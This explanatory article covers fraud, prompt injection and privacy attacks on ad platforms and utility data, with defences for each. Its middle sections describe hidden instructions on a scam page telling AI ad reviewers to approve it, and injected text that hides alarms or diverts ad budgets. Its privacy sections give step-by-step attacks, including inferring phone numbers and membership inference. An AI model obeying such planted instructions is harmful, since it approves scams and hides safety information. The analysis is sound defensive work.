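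The example assumes that the market calculates prices from estimated flows after the event. In Texas, the dispatch program produces the prices, so a false reading would have to arrive before dispatch and would probably also change the instructions sent to power plants. That makes the attack more dangerous but easier to notice.

No auction pricing rule would help here, because such rules work by changing bidders' incentives and the meter is not a bidder. But the trader must hold a position before the false readings arrive, and that leaves a record. A market operator can keep prices provisional until it has compared them with independent measurements, and can check who profited whenever a reading proves wrong. Profit alone does not prove manipulation, because someone also profits from accidental data errors.

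### Choosing among the defences

| Defence | What it costs the seller | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reserve price | Nothing if the seller knows the demand; otherwise the gain from learning | Changing demand |
| Reserve set from others' bids | A small loss that shrinks with more data; some unsold items | A lone bidder, very different bidders, cooperating accounts |
| Learning from outcomes, with delays | Slower adjustment; more experiments if the noise is unknown | Patient bidders |
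| Secret sampling and random prices | Revenue in the random rounds; heavy computation in the proven version | Patient bidders |
| Revealing the lowest winning bid | Nothing directly | Software that looks further ahead |

A seller should first check whether it needs to learn from bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) prove that, under standard assumptions, a constant reserve price is optimal when the seller already knows how bidders' values are distributed. Changing the reserve in response to bids would then only give bidders a reason to bid below their values. But when the seller was unsure whether its items were of a high or a low type, learning raised revenue by up to 23% in their numerical examples.

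Where learning is worthwhile and several similar advertisers compete, the strongest choice is to set each advertiser's reserve from the others' bids. This is the only method in the table that works against patient bidders who act alone, but it needs checks for linked accounts. With only one bidder, there are no other bids to use, so the seller has to rely on slow updates and random sampling, or borrow a reserve from similar markets where that bidder does not take part.

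Before launch, the seller can test a pricing model by running it against a simulated bidder that shades its bids and comparing the revenue with that from a fixed reserve. Some manipulation may be tolerable. In the two-bidder example, the seller still earned 0.383 per item with the learned reserve when one bidder shaded, against 0.333 with no reserve. In auctions with a single bidder, the seller earned almost nothing using the same model, so the test has to include them.

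## Using language models on text that attackers can write

Advertising platforms increasingly use language models to check advertisers' text and images for scams. A utility can use the same kind of model to search its manuals or summarise maintenance records. In both settings, outsiders write some of the text that the model reads, and any of them can include instructions meant for the model, which is called indirect prompt injection.

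### Why a model can follow the wrong instructions

A CTR model can only return a probability. Fake clicks can make that probability wrong, but they can't give the model a different task. A language model, however, receives its task as text. For ad review, the operator might write out the platform's rules and ask whether the advert breaks any of them. Software then adds the advert and the page it links to, and the model computes its answer from all of this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words).

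Unlike an ordinary program that opens a photograph, a language model may follow instructions written in the caption. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in the material they process, but this learned tendency can fail on unfamiliar wording.

If $s$ is the operator's text and $d$ is the advert with its page, the attacker is looking for

$$\max_{d\in D}\; P(\text{approve}\mid s,d)$$

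where $D$ contains the pages that would still persuade a customer to buy. This is an evasion attack, but without the limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. Text that customers can't see has no effect on sales, so the attacker can add as much of it as the page will hold. Writing it takes no mathematics and no copy of the model.

### What language models changed in ad review

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues, 2011) describes a tiered system that Google was already using to review adverts, which combined machine learning and semi-automated methods with human experts. Google needed the tiers because blocking an honest advertiser and letting a harmful advert through were both serious errors. Harmful adverts were also a very small share of the total, which makes a classifier hard to train.

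Language models let the automated tier judge more of what an advert means. Sharma's *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト* contrasts older keyword-based systems with Google's Gemini models, which assess an advert's intent alongside evidence such as the account's age and the pattern of its campaigns. Review is also faster, and by the end of 2025 Google was instantly reviewing most new responsive search adverts, according to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Instant decisions also help attackers, because a scammer can submit one variation after another until one passes or Google suspends the account.

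Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, including 602 million for violations closely associated with scams. According to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*, the total was 63% higher than in 2024, while the number of suspended accounts fell by 36%. Google also says that it made 80% fewer mistaken suspensions.

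The best-known figure is that Google stopped over 99% of these adverts before anyone saw them. The rest could number as many as 83 million. The percentage covers only adverts that Google eventually caught, so it doesn't measure how many Google missed.

Video is harder to review because a misleading claim may depend on the speech, the picture and the caption together. *BLM-Guard* (2026) presents a specialised model for short video adverts, on the grounds that fixed rules and general-purpose models both struggle with high-risk ones.

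### How many scam adverts get through

Internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give some idea of what a platform can miss. Reuters reported on them in late 2025, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. It projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. A Meta spokesman called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. (Meta's 15 billion counts each time an advert appeared, so it isn't comparable with Google's 602 million, which counts adverts.)

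Meta's systems had often flagged the advertisers already. But the company banned an advertiser only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and charged suspects below that level more to win an auction. Suppose that leaving a fraudster in place costs $M$ and banning an honest advertiser costs $B$. A platform that wants to minimise its expected cost should ban whenever

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,B$$

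where $p$ is the probability of fraud. A threshold of 95% is right only if $B$ is 19 times $M$. A high threshold also makes injection easier. If a language model contributes to the score, hidden text doesn't have to make a scam look honest. It only has to lower the score from 96% to 94%.

Better detection would not have stopped all of these adverts. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written rules, so a model that applied the rules perfectly would have passed the rest. To test the system, a Reuters reporter used agencies with access to specially protected accounts to buy adverts that promised a 10% weekly return. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta's own AI tool suggested improving them with new text about "our proven system".

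On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission found that millions of deceptive adverts had appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on an Associated Press report. Meta can respond before the final decision, and a confirmed breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

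### A scam page with instructions for the reviewer

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that the team found in December 2025. Customers saw an advert for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page's code also contained text addressed to an AI reviewer, with a claim that the advert had already passed its checks and an instruction to approve it.

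Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on the page. Some used text invisible to visitors, and others disguised the wording or repeated it in several languages. The attackers had labelled the attempts by method, which suggests they were working from a template or testing which methods worked.

This is good evidence that somebody tried to deceive an AI reviewer, but it doesn't establish that anyone succeeded. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in one heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in service. It does not name a platform that reviewed the page. Even if the advert ran, the platform may have used a keyword filter, or a model that never received the hidden text.

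Google looked for similar text across the public web, using an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It searched for familiar phrases, had Gemini classify the results, and then had people check them. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. A few were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not say how many pages that represents.

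The two surveys agree fairly well. In Unit 42's data, the largest group of attempts (28.6%) aimed to make a model produce irrelevant output, and only 9.5% aimed to get past content moderation (one of its charts shows 5.5%). Google's method would tend to miss the more careful attackers, because it left out most social media and searched for familiar phrases, which can overlook disguised ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

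Google's early searches for prompt injection phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. An ad platform that rejected every page containing such phrases would block security companies that write about the subject, along with scammers.

### Agents that buy adverts

An agent that buys advertising space may read publishers' descriptions of their sites, performance reports, messages from sales staff and the pages where the adverts will appear. A dishonest publisher could add a sentence to any of these telling the agent to move its budget to their site. A search of public sources found no documented attack of this kind on an ad-buying agent. Unit 42 found the closest cases, which were web pages written to make AI agents buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. An ad-buying agent may be an easier target than most because it is meant to spend money, so one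 more payment doesn't look strange.

The possible loss depends on what the agent can do. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant a low risk if it can only summarise pages, but a valuable target if it can send emails or make payments.

Suppose an agent divides $10,000 a day among many publishers, and one of them normally gets $500. If the agent can set any amount, following a single injected instruction could give that publisher the whole budget. Now suppose separate software caps each publisher at $1,000 a day and limits increases to 20% a day. The publisher can then gain at most $100 on the first day and about $1,180 over the first four. These limits hold however persuasive the text is, because the software that enforces them doesn't read it.

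The agent's owner also has to make sure the agent can't change the cap. If the agent can change it through the account it uses to place orders, an attacker can inject an instruction telling it to raise the cap before placing an order.

### Assistants that read manuals and tickets

For infrastructure, joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (OT), because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate (produce plausible but false information). The guidance lists prompt injection separately, as a security risk, so its advice would still apply even if prompt injection were completely solved.

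Language models have many uses that don't involve safety decisions, such as finding a page in a manual or summarising the week's repairs. The text for these uses comes from many people. Contractors write up their visits, vendors send advisories, and customers' complaints may become tickets automatically.

For example, a contractor's ticket about a pump might include a line telling AI assistants to leave the pump's pressure alarm out of their summaries because the alarm is faulty. The assistant can't operate any equipment, but the next shift reads its summary and doesn't learn about the alarm. The employee in the CSIRO review's grid scenario could question the recommendation, but here the summary gives the next shift no sign that anything is missing.

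A ticket can also do harm without containing an instruction. If it gives the wrong pressure limit for a valve, a model that ignores every instruction in the ticket may still repeat the wrong limit, so defences against injection don't help. The assistant should show the passage it relied on, and staff should take limits from the approved engineering documents instead of from tickets. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear.

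To keep injected instructions from reaching equipment, CISA prefers designs in which the OT network sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An assistant that works on exported copies of the data can still give bad advice about a valve, but it cannot send the valve a command. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from staff and other machines. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether an engineer or the assistant closed a ticket.

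### Separating instructions from data

The most direct defence is to show the model more clearly which text to obey. One early method, spotlighting, separates untrusted text from the operator's instructions, for example by putting the untrusted text between markers and telling the model to treat everything inside them as material to judge. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source and to resist example injections. Unit 42 judges that this training reduces known attacks "to some extent" and recommends also building defences into the system's design.

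Markers are also text, so an attacker can try to imitate them. The scam page included text meant to close the block of data early, followed by a false approval. A platform can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each review, but the text inside the block may still influence the model's decision.

The clearest measurements come from program code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive, with added comments claiming that the programs were safe. A moderate number of comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while very many comments made several models more suspicious. Program length mattered more. In the largest files, the models missed over four-fifths of the malicious programs, whatever the comments claimed. These figures are from spring 2026 and may not carry over to newer models or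 to adverts, but they are a reason to test a reviewer on long pages as well as on hidden instructions.

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the analysis, since they don't affect what a program does. The equivalent for an advert is to give the model only what a customer would see. A separate program can search the hidden text and report anything that seems written for a reviewer. That search would have found much of the text on the scam page, but it would miss visible instructions, which made up 37.8% of the cases in Unit 42's data. Some of those were in page footers that few visitors read.

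### Narrow answers

An operator can also restrict what the model may return. If ordinary software accepts only "approve", "reject" or "refer to a person" from the model, an injected instruction can't make the model send an email or reveal its rules, but it could still make the model approve a scam.

It is safer to ask the model for facts and let ordinary software make the decision. A developer might ask the model whether the page promises an investment return, what rate it promises, and which company it names. A fixed rule then rejects any page that promises 10% a week. An attacker now has to make the model give a particular wrong answer, and the software can check some answers, such as the rate, by searching the page for them. Cloudflare similarly advises asking about one kind of abuse at a time instead of whether something is abusive in general. However, fixed rules cover only the tricks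 somebody has thought of, as Singapore's police found.

The software also needs a rule for answers that don't fit the format. In Cloudflare's tests, some of the most capable models responded to huge numbers of comments with garbled text or refusals. If the software treats a missing "reject" as approval, an attacker can get an advert approved without deceiving the model. The software should send answers it can't read to a person and hold the advert until that person has reviewed it.

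### Checking the advertiser as well as the text

Checks on an advertiser's identity, payment and account history are useful because they don't depend on the model's reading of the page, where hidden text could mislead it. According to Reuters, Meta found in tests that verifying every advertiser in a market reduced scam adverts there by as much as 29%, but its systems then showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam adverts fell by 96% after measures that included verification, fines and the government's own AI scanner.

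Suppose a language model catches 90% of scams normally and 67% when the page contains misleading text, like the weaker model in Cloudflare's test, and that verification separately stops 29%. The share that gets through is

$$0.10\times 0.71\approx 7\%\quad\text{normally, and}\quad 0.33\times 0.71\approx 23\%\quad\text{under attack.}$$

Without verification, the shares would be 10% and 33%. Multiplying is correct only if the two checks fail independently. They may not, because a scammer who can rent a verified account is probably also better at writing text that fools the model.

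The platform should visit the page again after approval, from an ordinary phone or home connection. A page that is harmless during review can change an hour later. Consultants hired by Meta also found companies selling tools that make fraudulent adverts look innocent.

### What people can review

Human reviewers can check only a small share of adverts. Google blocked or removed about 23 million adverts a day in 2025. Reviewing 1% of those for two minutes each would take about 950 eight-hour shifts every day.

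Whether an advert runs while it waits for review matters as much as the review itself. Meta let flagged adverts from its large Chinese partner agencies keep running until a person could check them, which could take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Holding adverts back prevents this but also delays honest advertisers. A reasonable compromise is to hold adverts that come from new accounts or promise money, and let other adverts from long-standing advertisers run during review, though this makes old accounts more valuable to thieves.

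*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) tested language models on influencers' posts, including 95 that human annotators had disagreed on or were unsure about. The models were weak on ambiguous posts, and sometimes cited irrelevant or invented law even when they labeled a post correctly. The paper recommends sending cases with the most serious errors to a person. That person should see the page as a customer sees it, with any hidden text marked, before reading the model's explanation, because text that misled the model may also have shaped the explanation.

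## Preventing leaks of personal and operational data

Hidden instructions can make a language model reveal data it has read, but most personal data leaves an advertising system without any trick, because the system sends it out in the course of normal business. Data can leak in four ways:

- Data sent out by design, such as the visitor's details in a bid request.
- Targeting and reporting tools, which give advertisers figures about groups that they can sometimes narrow to one person.
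- Model outputs, from which an outsider may work out what was in the training data or build a copy of the model.
- Stolen data stores, such as a broker's location records or a utility's network diagrams.

Passwords and encryption mainly prevent theft. They do little to stop leaks through the other three routes, which are open to authorized users.

### What a bid request gives away

An ad exchange sends details about the visitor to every company that might bid, including those that lose the auction. The best-documented abuse is in *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission announced against a data broker in December 2024. A bid request contained the phone's advertising identifier (a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps), the time, the name of the app and the make of the phone. It also contained precise coordinates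 if the owner had turned on location sharing.

According to the complaint, Mobilewalla kept these details even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms prohibited this. By its own estimate, it collected about 77 million identifiers with locations in 2018 and more than 273 million in 2019. Advertising identifiers don't include names, but Mobilewalla used phones' evening locations, which are usually their owners' homes, to find home addresses. It also identified phones that had been at maternity clinics to build an audience of pregnant women, and tracked nurses for a client that wanted to recruit them.

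The FTC's final order bans Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose other than bidding. The agency says this was the first time it had alleged that the practice was unfair. But the order binds only one company, and the flow of data has continued. *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) reports that U.S. Customs and Border Protection used location data from the advertising industry to track phones. CPJ's *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how a Belgian journalist got two weeks of phone locations from a U.S. broker for free and identified people in them, including a colleague.

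App developers can expose their users' data without meaning to. In *Developers*, Cohen and Budington (August 2026) identified several advertising software kits that share location by default once the user has allowed the app to use it. A developer who installs such a kit has to find the setting and switch it off.

An exchange can't check what a losing bidder does with the data, so the reliable remedy is to send less of it. For example, coordinates rounded to two decimal places locate a phone only to within about a kilometre. That is precise enough to advertise a local restaurant but too coarse to identify a house in a city, though it might still identify an isolated farm. The exchange could also send the identifier only to the winner, but bidders would then find it harder to limit how often one person sees an advert.

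### Narrowing a targeting tool to one person

*Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2010) showed that an advertiser could learn a Facebook user's private details without receiving any data about that user. The advertiser chose enough known facts, such as a town, an employer and a school, to single out one person. It then ran several campaigns that differed only in their guess at a private detail, such as the person's age. Facebook showed only the advert with the correct guess, so the campaign that recorded a view revealed the answer.

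Facebook responded by steering advertisers towards a broader audience when the estimated reach was below about 20 people. Korolova pointed out that an attacker could create 20 fake accounts that matched the ad's targeting criteria. These accounts would raise the estimated reach, but if nobody logged in to them, any view of the ad would still have to come from the target.

Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, found a similar weakness in a tool that let advertisers upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to its users, counted anyone who appeared twice only once, and displayed the approximate size of the audience. That was enough to find somebody's phone number from an email address:

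1. Upload a list of every possible phone number with, say, a 4 as its last digit.
2. Add the person's email address to the list.
3. If the audience grows by one, the person was not already on the list, so the last digit isn't 4. If it stays the same, the digit is 4.
4. Repeat for the other digits.

Seventy lists are enough to find seven unknown digits, whereas guessing the whole number could take ten million attempts. Facebook rounded the audience sizes, but the researchers could pad a list until adding one more person changed the rounded figure. The attack cost nothing because it didn't require running an advert. Facebook fixed the flaw by combining the researchers' proposal, which changed how Facebook removed duplicates, with a measure of its own.

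Minimum audience sizes and rounding failed in both cases because they depend on the attacker not knowing who else is in the group. An attacker can fill the group with accounts it controls or people it has already counted.

### When somebody steals the data

In January 2025, the location data company Unacast told Norway's data protection authority that an intruder had broken into its subsidiary Gravy Analytics. The intruder used a misappropriated key to reach a web server, according to Digital Watch's *Norwegian data authority notified after Unacast hack*, and took an unknown number of files, according to The Record's *Major location data broker reports hack to Norwegian authorities*. Experts told Reuters that the data published online looked genuine. 404 Media examined part of it and linked it to real-time bidding, so many of the people affected had probably never heard of Gravy Analytics.

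Short-lived keys, which the FBI recommends for other reasons, would make this kind of break-in harder. Deleting data sooner limits the damage if one succeeds. Mobilewalla advertised more than five years of stored data, and a broker that kept only 30 days would expose about a sixtieth as much in a single theft.

### What meters and engineering files reveal

Utilities also hold data about people's daily lives. Even daily totals of electricity use show when a family is on holiday, which would be useful to a burglar. Half-hourly readings can show when a household gets up, goes out and goes to bed, and much more frequent readings can also show which appliances it uses, possibly including medical equipment. For example, a kettle that draws 3 kilowatts for three minutes uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours. In a half-hourly reading, that looks the same as a 300-watt appliance left on for the whole half hour.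 In readings taken every second, it appears as a jump of 3 kilowatts that ends after three minutes, a pattern few other appliances produce.

A model that forecasts demand for a neighbourhood doesn't need readings from individual homes. The utility can keep those readings in the billing system and give the model only the total for all the homes on a line.

Flow rates and temperatures from an industrial plant can reveal how much it produces, when its shifts change and perhaps how it makes its product. They also show what normal operation looks like, which helps an attacker choose false readings that a detector will accept. Engineering files are even more useful to an attacker. They include network diagrams, which help with false data injection, and logic diagrams, which show what conditions trigger an automatic shutdown. CISA and its partner agencies also list safety information and the sequence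 of operations among the files to protect first.

The agencies also warn that a model trained on short-lived readings may keep them accessible or preserve them in statistical form. An operator who deletes last year's readings therefore still has to decide what to do with the models trained on them. Someone who obtained a model of a pumping station could query it for the expected pressures at 3 a.m. and learn the station's routine without seeing the original readings.

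The agencies add that gathering operational data in one place for AI creates a risk, because an intruder can use that data to plan a more precise attack. They advise against giving sensitive data to models that outside companies host. An operator that has to do so depends on the vendor's contract terms and one-way data transfer for protection.

### Working out what was in the training data

The evidence that model outputs leak data comes mainly from laboratory attacks rather than known incidents. Most of the relevant work concerns recommender systems, which, like advertising models, rank items by what a person is likely to choose. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attacks.

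One of the simplest tests whether a recommender learned from a particular person. It needs only the person's past choices and the list of recommendations they receive:

1. Open an empty account and note what the system recommends to a stranger. These are usually popular items.
2. Represent every item as a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers.
3. Measure how close the person's recommendations are to their own past choices, and how close they are to the popular items.
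4. If the past choices are closer, conclude that the person's data was in the training set.

The method did about as well as earlier attacks that first had to train a substitute recommender. But it fails when a system can personalise recommendations for people it has never trained on, as many modern systems can. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) covers systems that personalise for both existing and new users, and reports better results than previous methods. Short lists also make the attack harder. An advertising space normally shows one advert, and He et al. note that even ten recommendations often give only a weak signal.

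Learning that someone's data was used to train a large platform's model reveals little, because nearly everyone's was. Revealing that the data included a particular purchase or click, such as the purchase of a treatment for a rare disease, is more serious. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether a model was trained on such a record. The tester trains many models on similar data, half with the record and half without, and notes the score each model gives the record. The tester then fits a bell curve to each set of scores and checks which curve better matches the real model's score.

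Suppose models trained with the record give it an average score of 0.60, models trained without it give 0.40, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. The real model gives 0.55. That score is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(0.55-0.40)^2-(0.55-0.60)^2}{2\times 0.10^2}\right)=e\approx 2.7$$

times as likely if the record was in the training data. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of this, the chance is now about 23%. That is far from proof, and most people's records would give no stronger evidence. A model is most likely to give away unusual records, because few others in the data resemble them.

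Outsiders rarely see such scores, so He and colleagues describe this kind of test mainly as a way for developers to find the users most at risk. It is a sensible check before releasing a model. A tester should measure how many records the attack identifies with almost no false positives, since an attack with unremarkable average accuracy may still identify a few people with near certainty.

Applying these results to an energy model is an extrapolation. In principle, the same test would work on a forecasting model trained on data from individual households, where each record is one home's consumption, but not on one trained only on neighbourhood totals.

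### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means sending a model many inputs, recording its outputs, and training a copy to give the same answers. Some models need very few queries. In logistic regression, a common basis for click prediction, the predicted probability $p$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

Each exact answer gives one equation, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries reveal all $d$ weights and the constant $b$. For example, if the prediction is 1% for a new visitor and 2% for an otherwise identical returning visitor, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, so the weight for "returning" is 0.70. If the system rounds its answers to whole percentages, the weight could be anything from 0 to 1.6, so the attacker needs many more queries.

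Attackers can also copy a recommender that returns only ranked lists. An attack described by He and colleagues trains a substitute model to recommend the same items in the same order. The original never reveals its scores, but the attacker can inspect the substitute's scores and use them for membership inference. In one version, the attacker has no data and uses the substitute to generate fake browsing histories to send as queries, although this works less well.

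Copying a model can also help an attacker carry out other attacks, such as the power grid attack that relied on a substitute model. The model's owner can limit the number of queries per customer, return rounded scores or only a decision, and keep old outputs out of shared logs. These measures slow copying but do not prevent it, since a customer can divide queries among several accounts. Withholding exact scores may also affect honest customers who need them.

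### Putting a limit on what a model can reveal

Differential privacy works whatever the attacker already knows, which is its main advantage over rounding and minimum group sizes. Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2022), in *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, use the standard definition. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that includes some randomness is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

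$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results. In other words, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a record was in the data, $\varepsilon$ determines how far the model can raise that estimate (ignoring $\delta$):

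| $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^\varepsilon$ | The attacker's 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A company that advertises differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 promises very little protection, although a real attack may reveal much less than the guarantee allows.

The definition also depends on what counts as one record. If each advert view is a record and a person has 20 views in the data, a guarantee of 0.5 per view adds up to 10 for that person. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), which presents a bidding dataset for testing private advertising systems, distinguishes this per-view privacy from user-level privacy, which covers everything one person contributed. A buyer should ask which one a vendor means.

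### Hiding who bought something

Sometimes only the outcome is secret. The platform already has the details of a click, for example, but the advertiser does not want to reveal whether that person went on to buy something. Label privacy protects only this last piece of information, and the simplest way to provide it is randomised response. Before sending each label, the advertiser keeps it with probability

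$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise reverses it. With $\varepsilon=2$, it keeps 88% of the labels and reverses 12%.

Take 100,000 clicks with a true conversion rate of 1%. About 881 of the 1,000 real conversions remain marked as conversions, and about 11,801 of the 99,000 other clicks become false ones. The data now shows a rate of 12.7%, and only 6.9% of the apparent conversions are real, so anyone on the list can plausibly deny having bought anything. The platform can still recover the overall rate $r$ from the reported rate $q$, because it knows how often labels were reversed:

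$$r=\frac{q-0.119}{0.881-0.119}$$

The price is precision. Without privacy, the standard error of the estimated rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.03\text{ percentage points.}$$

With randomised response it is

$$\frac{1}{0.762}\sqrt{\frac{0.127\times 0.873}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.14\text{ percentage points.}$$

A large advertiser can accept a rate of 1% plus or minus 0.14 percentage points. It would need about 19 times as many clicks to regain the original precision. A small shop with 1,000 clicks would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% rate it is trying to measure.

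Without the same correction, a model trained on these labels will predict conversion rates more than ten times too high. The method also has to change when the label is an amount of money, which cannot simply be reversed. *RPWithPrior* (2026) addresses this case, and it predicts sales amounts in a public log from the advertising company Criteo better than several standard ways of adding noise.

### Training with noisy gradients

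To protect the visitor's details as well as the label, developers can add noise during training. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the model's weights that would reduce its error (the gradient), and applies the average. The private version, DP-SGD, adds two steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to that length, so that no single example can have a large effect.
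3. Average the gradients and add random noise, scaled to $C$.
4. Update the model, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total that gives the final $\varepsilon$.

Larger batches help because the noise only has to be large enough to hide one example among many. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and one setting of $C$, Denison and colleagues' click model learned nothing from batches of 1,024 examples, but it became useful with batches 16 times as large and more passes through the data.

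Most of the team worked at Google. They trained the click model on about 40 million public examples from Criteo and the other two models on private data. The table gives the increase in error compared with ordinary training:

| $\varepsilon$ | Predicting clicks | Predicting whether a click leads to a conversion | Predicting the number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
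| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

For clicks, the error is the chance that the model ranks an advert that nobody clicked above one that somebody did. At the strictest privacy setting, it rose from 19.4% to about 22.5%. In 2022 this was encouraging, because many had thought DP-SGD unworkable for advertising data. But click-prediction researchers often consider an improvement of 0.1 percentage points worthwhile, so a platform would probably consider a loss of three points serious. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy, increased the error by 5.6%, so relaxing the guarantee doesn't recover all the lost accuracy. The guarantee also covered single examples rather than people, and didn't account for the privacy loss from choosing the training settings.

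Denison and colleagues compared DP-SGD with randomised response on labels. Randomised response gave better predictions when $\varepsilon$ was large, but DP-SGD did better when $\varepsilon$ was small, even though it protects more. At a small $\varepsilon$, randomised response flips nearly half the labels, which leaves little to learn from.

A later paper, *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024), proposes a compromise that protects only sensitive details, such as how often someone has looked at a product, and not harmless ones, such as the publisher's site and the type of browser. No advertising platform appears to have published an account of training its main click model with DP-SGD. The publicly known deployments use differential privacy to measure campaigns, which is easier because a report contains a few totals instead of millions of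 weights.

### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning leaves the data where it is. A central server sends a model to each phone or utility, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the model. The server then averages these changes. This avoids a central store of data that somebody could steal, but the changes can still reveal the data.

Suppose a home trains a simple linear forecaster on a single day. The change to each weight is proportional to the forecast error times the matching input, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If the server receives changes of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.10 for three weights and 0.50 for the constant, dividing by 0.50 gives the exact inputs of 0.4, 1.9 and 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Averaging over many days makes the recovered values less exact but doesn't remove the leak. He and colleagues report that federated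 recommenders may also reveal membership through their shared updates. A careful design therefore adds noise and uses cryptography so that the server can read only the sum of the updates. It also needs a defence against participants who send poisoned updates.

A data clean room is a controlled environment in which two companies combine their records and receive only approved results. An advertiser can match its list of buyers with a platform's list of people who saw the advert, without either company seeing the other's list. The results can still reveal personal data. If one query returns 412 buyers and the same query without one particular person returns 411, that person bought something. A rule that every group must contain at least 50 people would allow both queries. The operator therefore has to add noise to the results and limit the number of queries, as well as prevent anyone from exporting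 the records. *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a clean room with differential privacy to predict conversions.

### What became of the Privacy Sandbox

Google's Privacy Sandbox, announced in 2019 as a replacement for third-party cookies, was the largest attempt to build such protections into the web. Third-party cookies are small files that let an advertising company follow one browser across many sites. Under Privacy Sandbox, the browser would instead work out a person's interests, run some auctions and match adverts to purchases on the person's device, and send out only limited or noisy results.

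In mid-2024, Google decided to keep third-party cookies after all, which removed advertisers' main reason to switch to its Privacy Sandbox. On October 17, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire most of the project, including its tools for interest-based advertising and for measuring conversions, partly because of low adoption. Google scheduled the tools' removal from Chrome for July 2026.

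Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Use was already falling before the announcement. Among sites where the researchers accepted cookies, the share using the tool for on-device auctions fell from about 8% to almost nothing, and only 41 companies were still using any part of the project at the end. The one part that succeeded was partitioned cookies, which an advertising company can't read across sites. About half of the sites used them, though 75% still used the traditional kind.

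The design also had technical weaknesses. Grib and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers identified people from the interests the browser disclosed, or sent information out of the auctions through hidden channels. Low adoption seems to have mattered more. A company that can still use ordinary cookies has little reason to rebuild its systems around noisier data.

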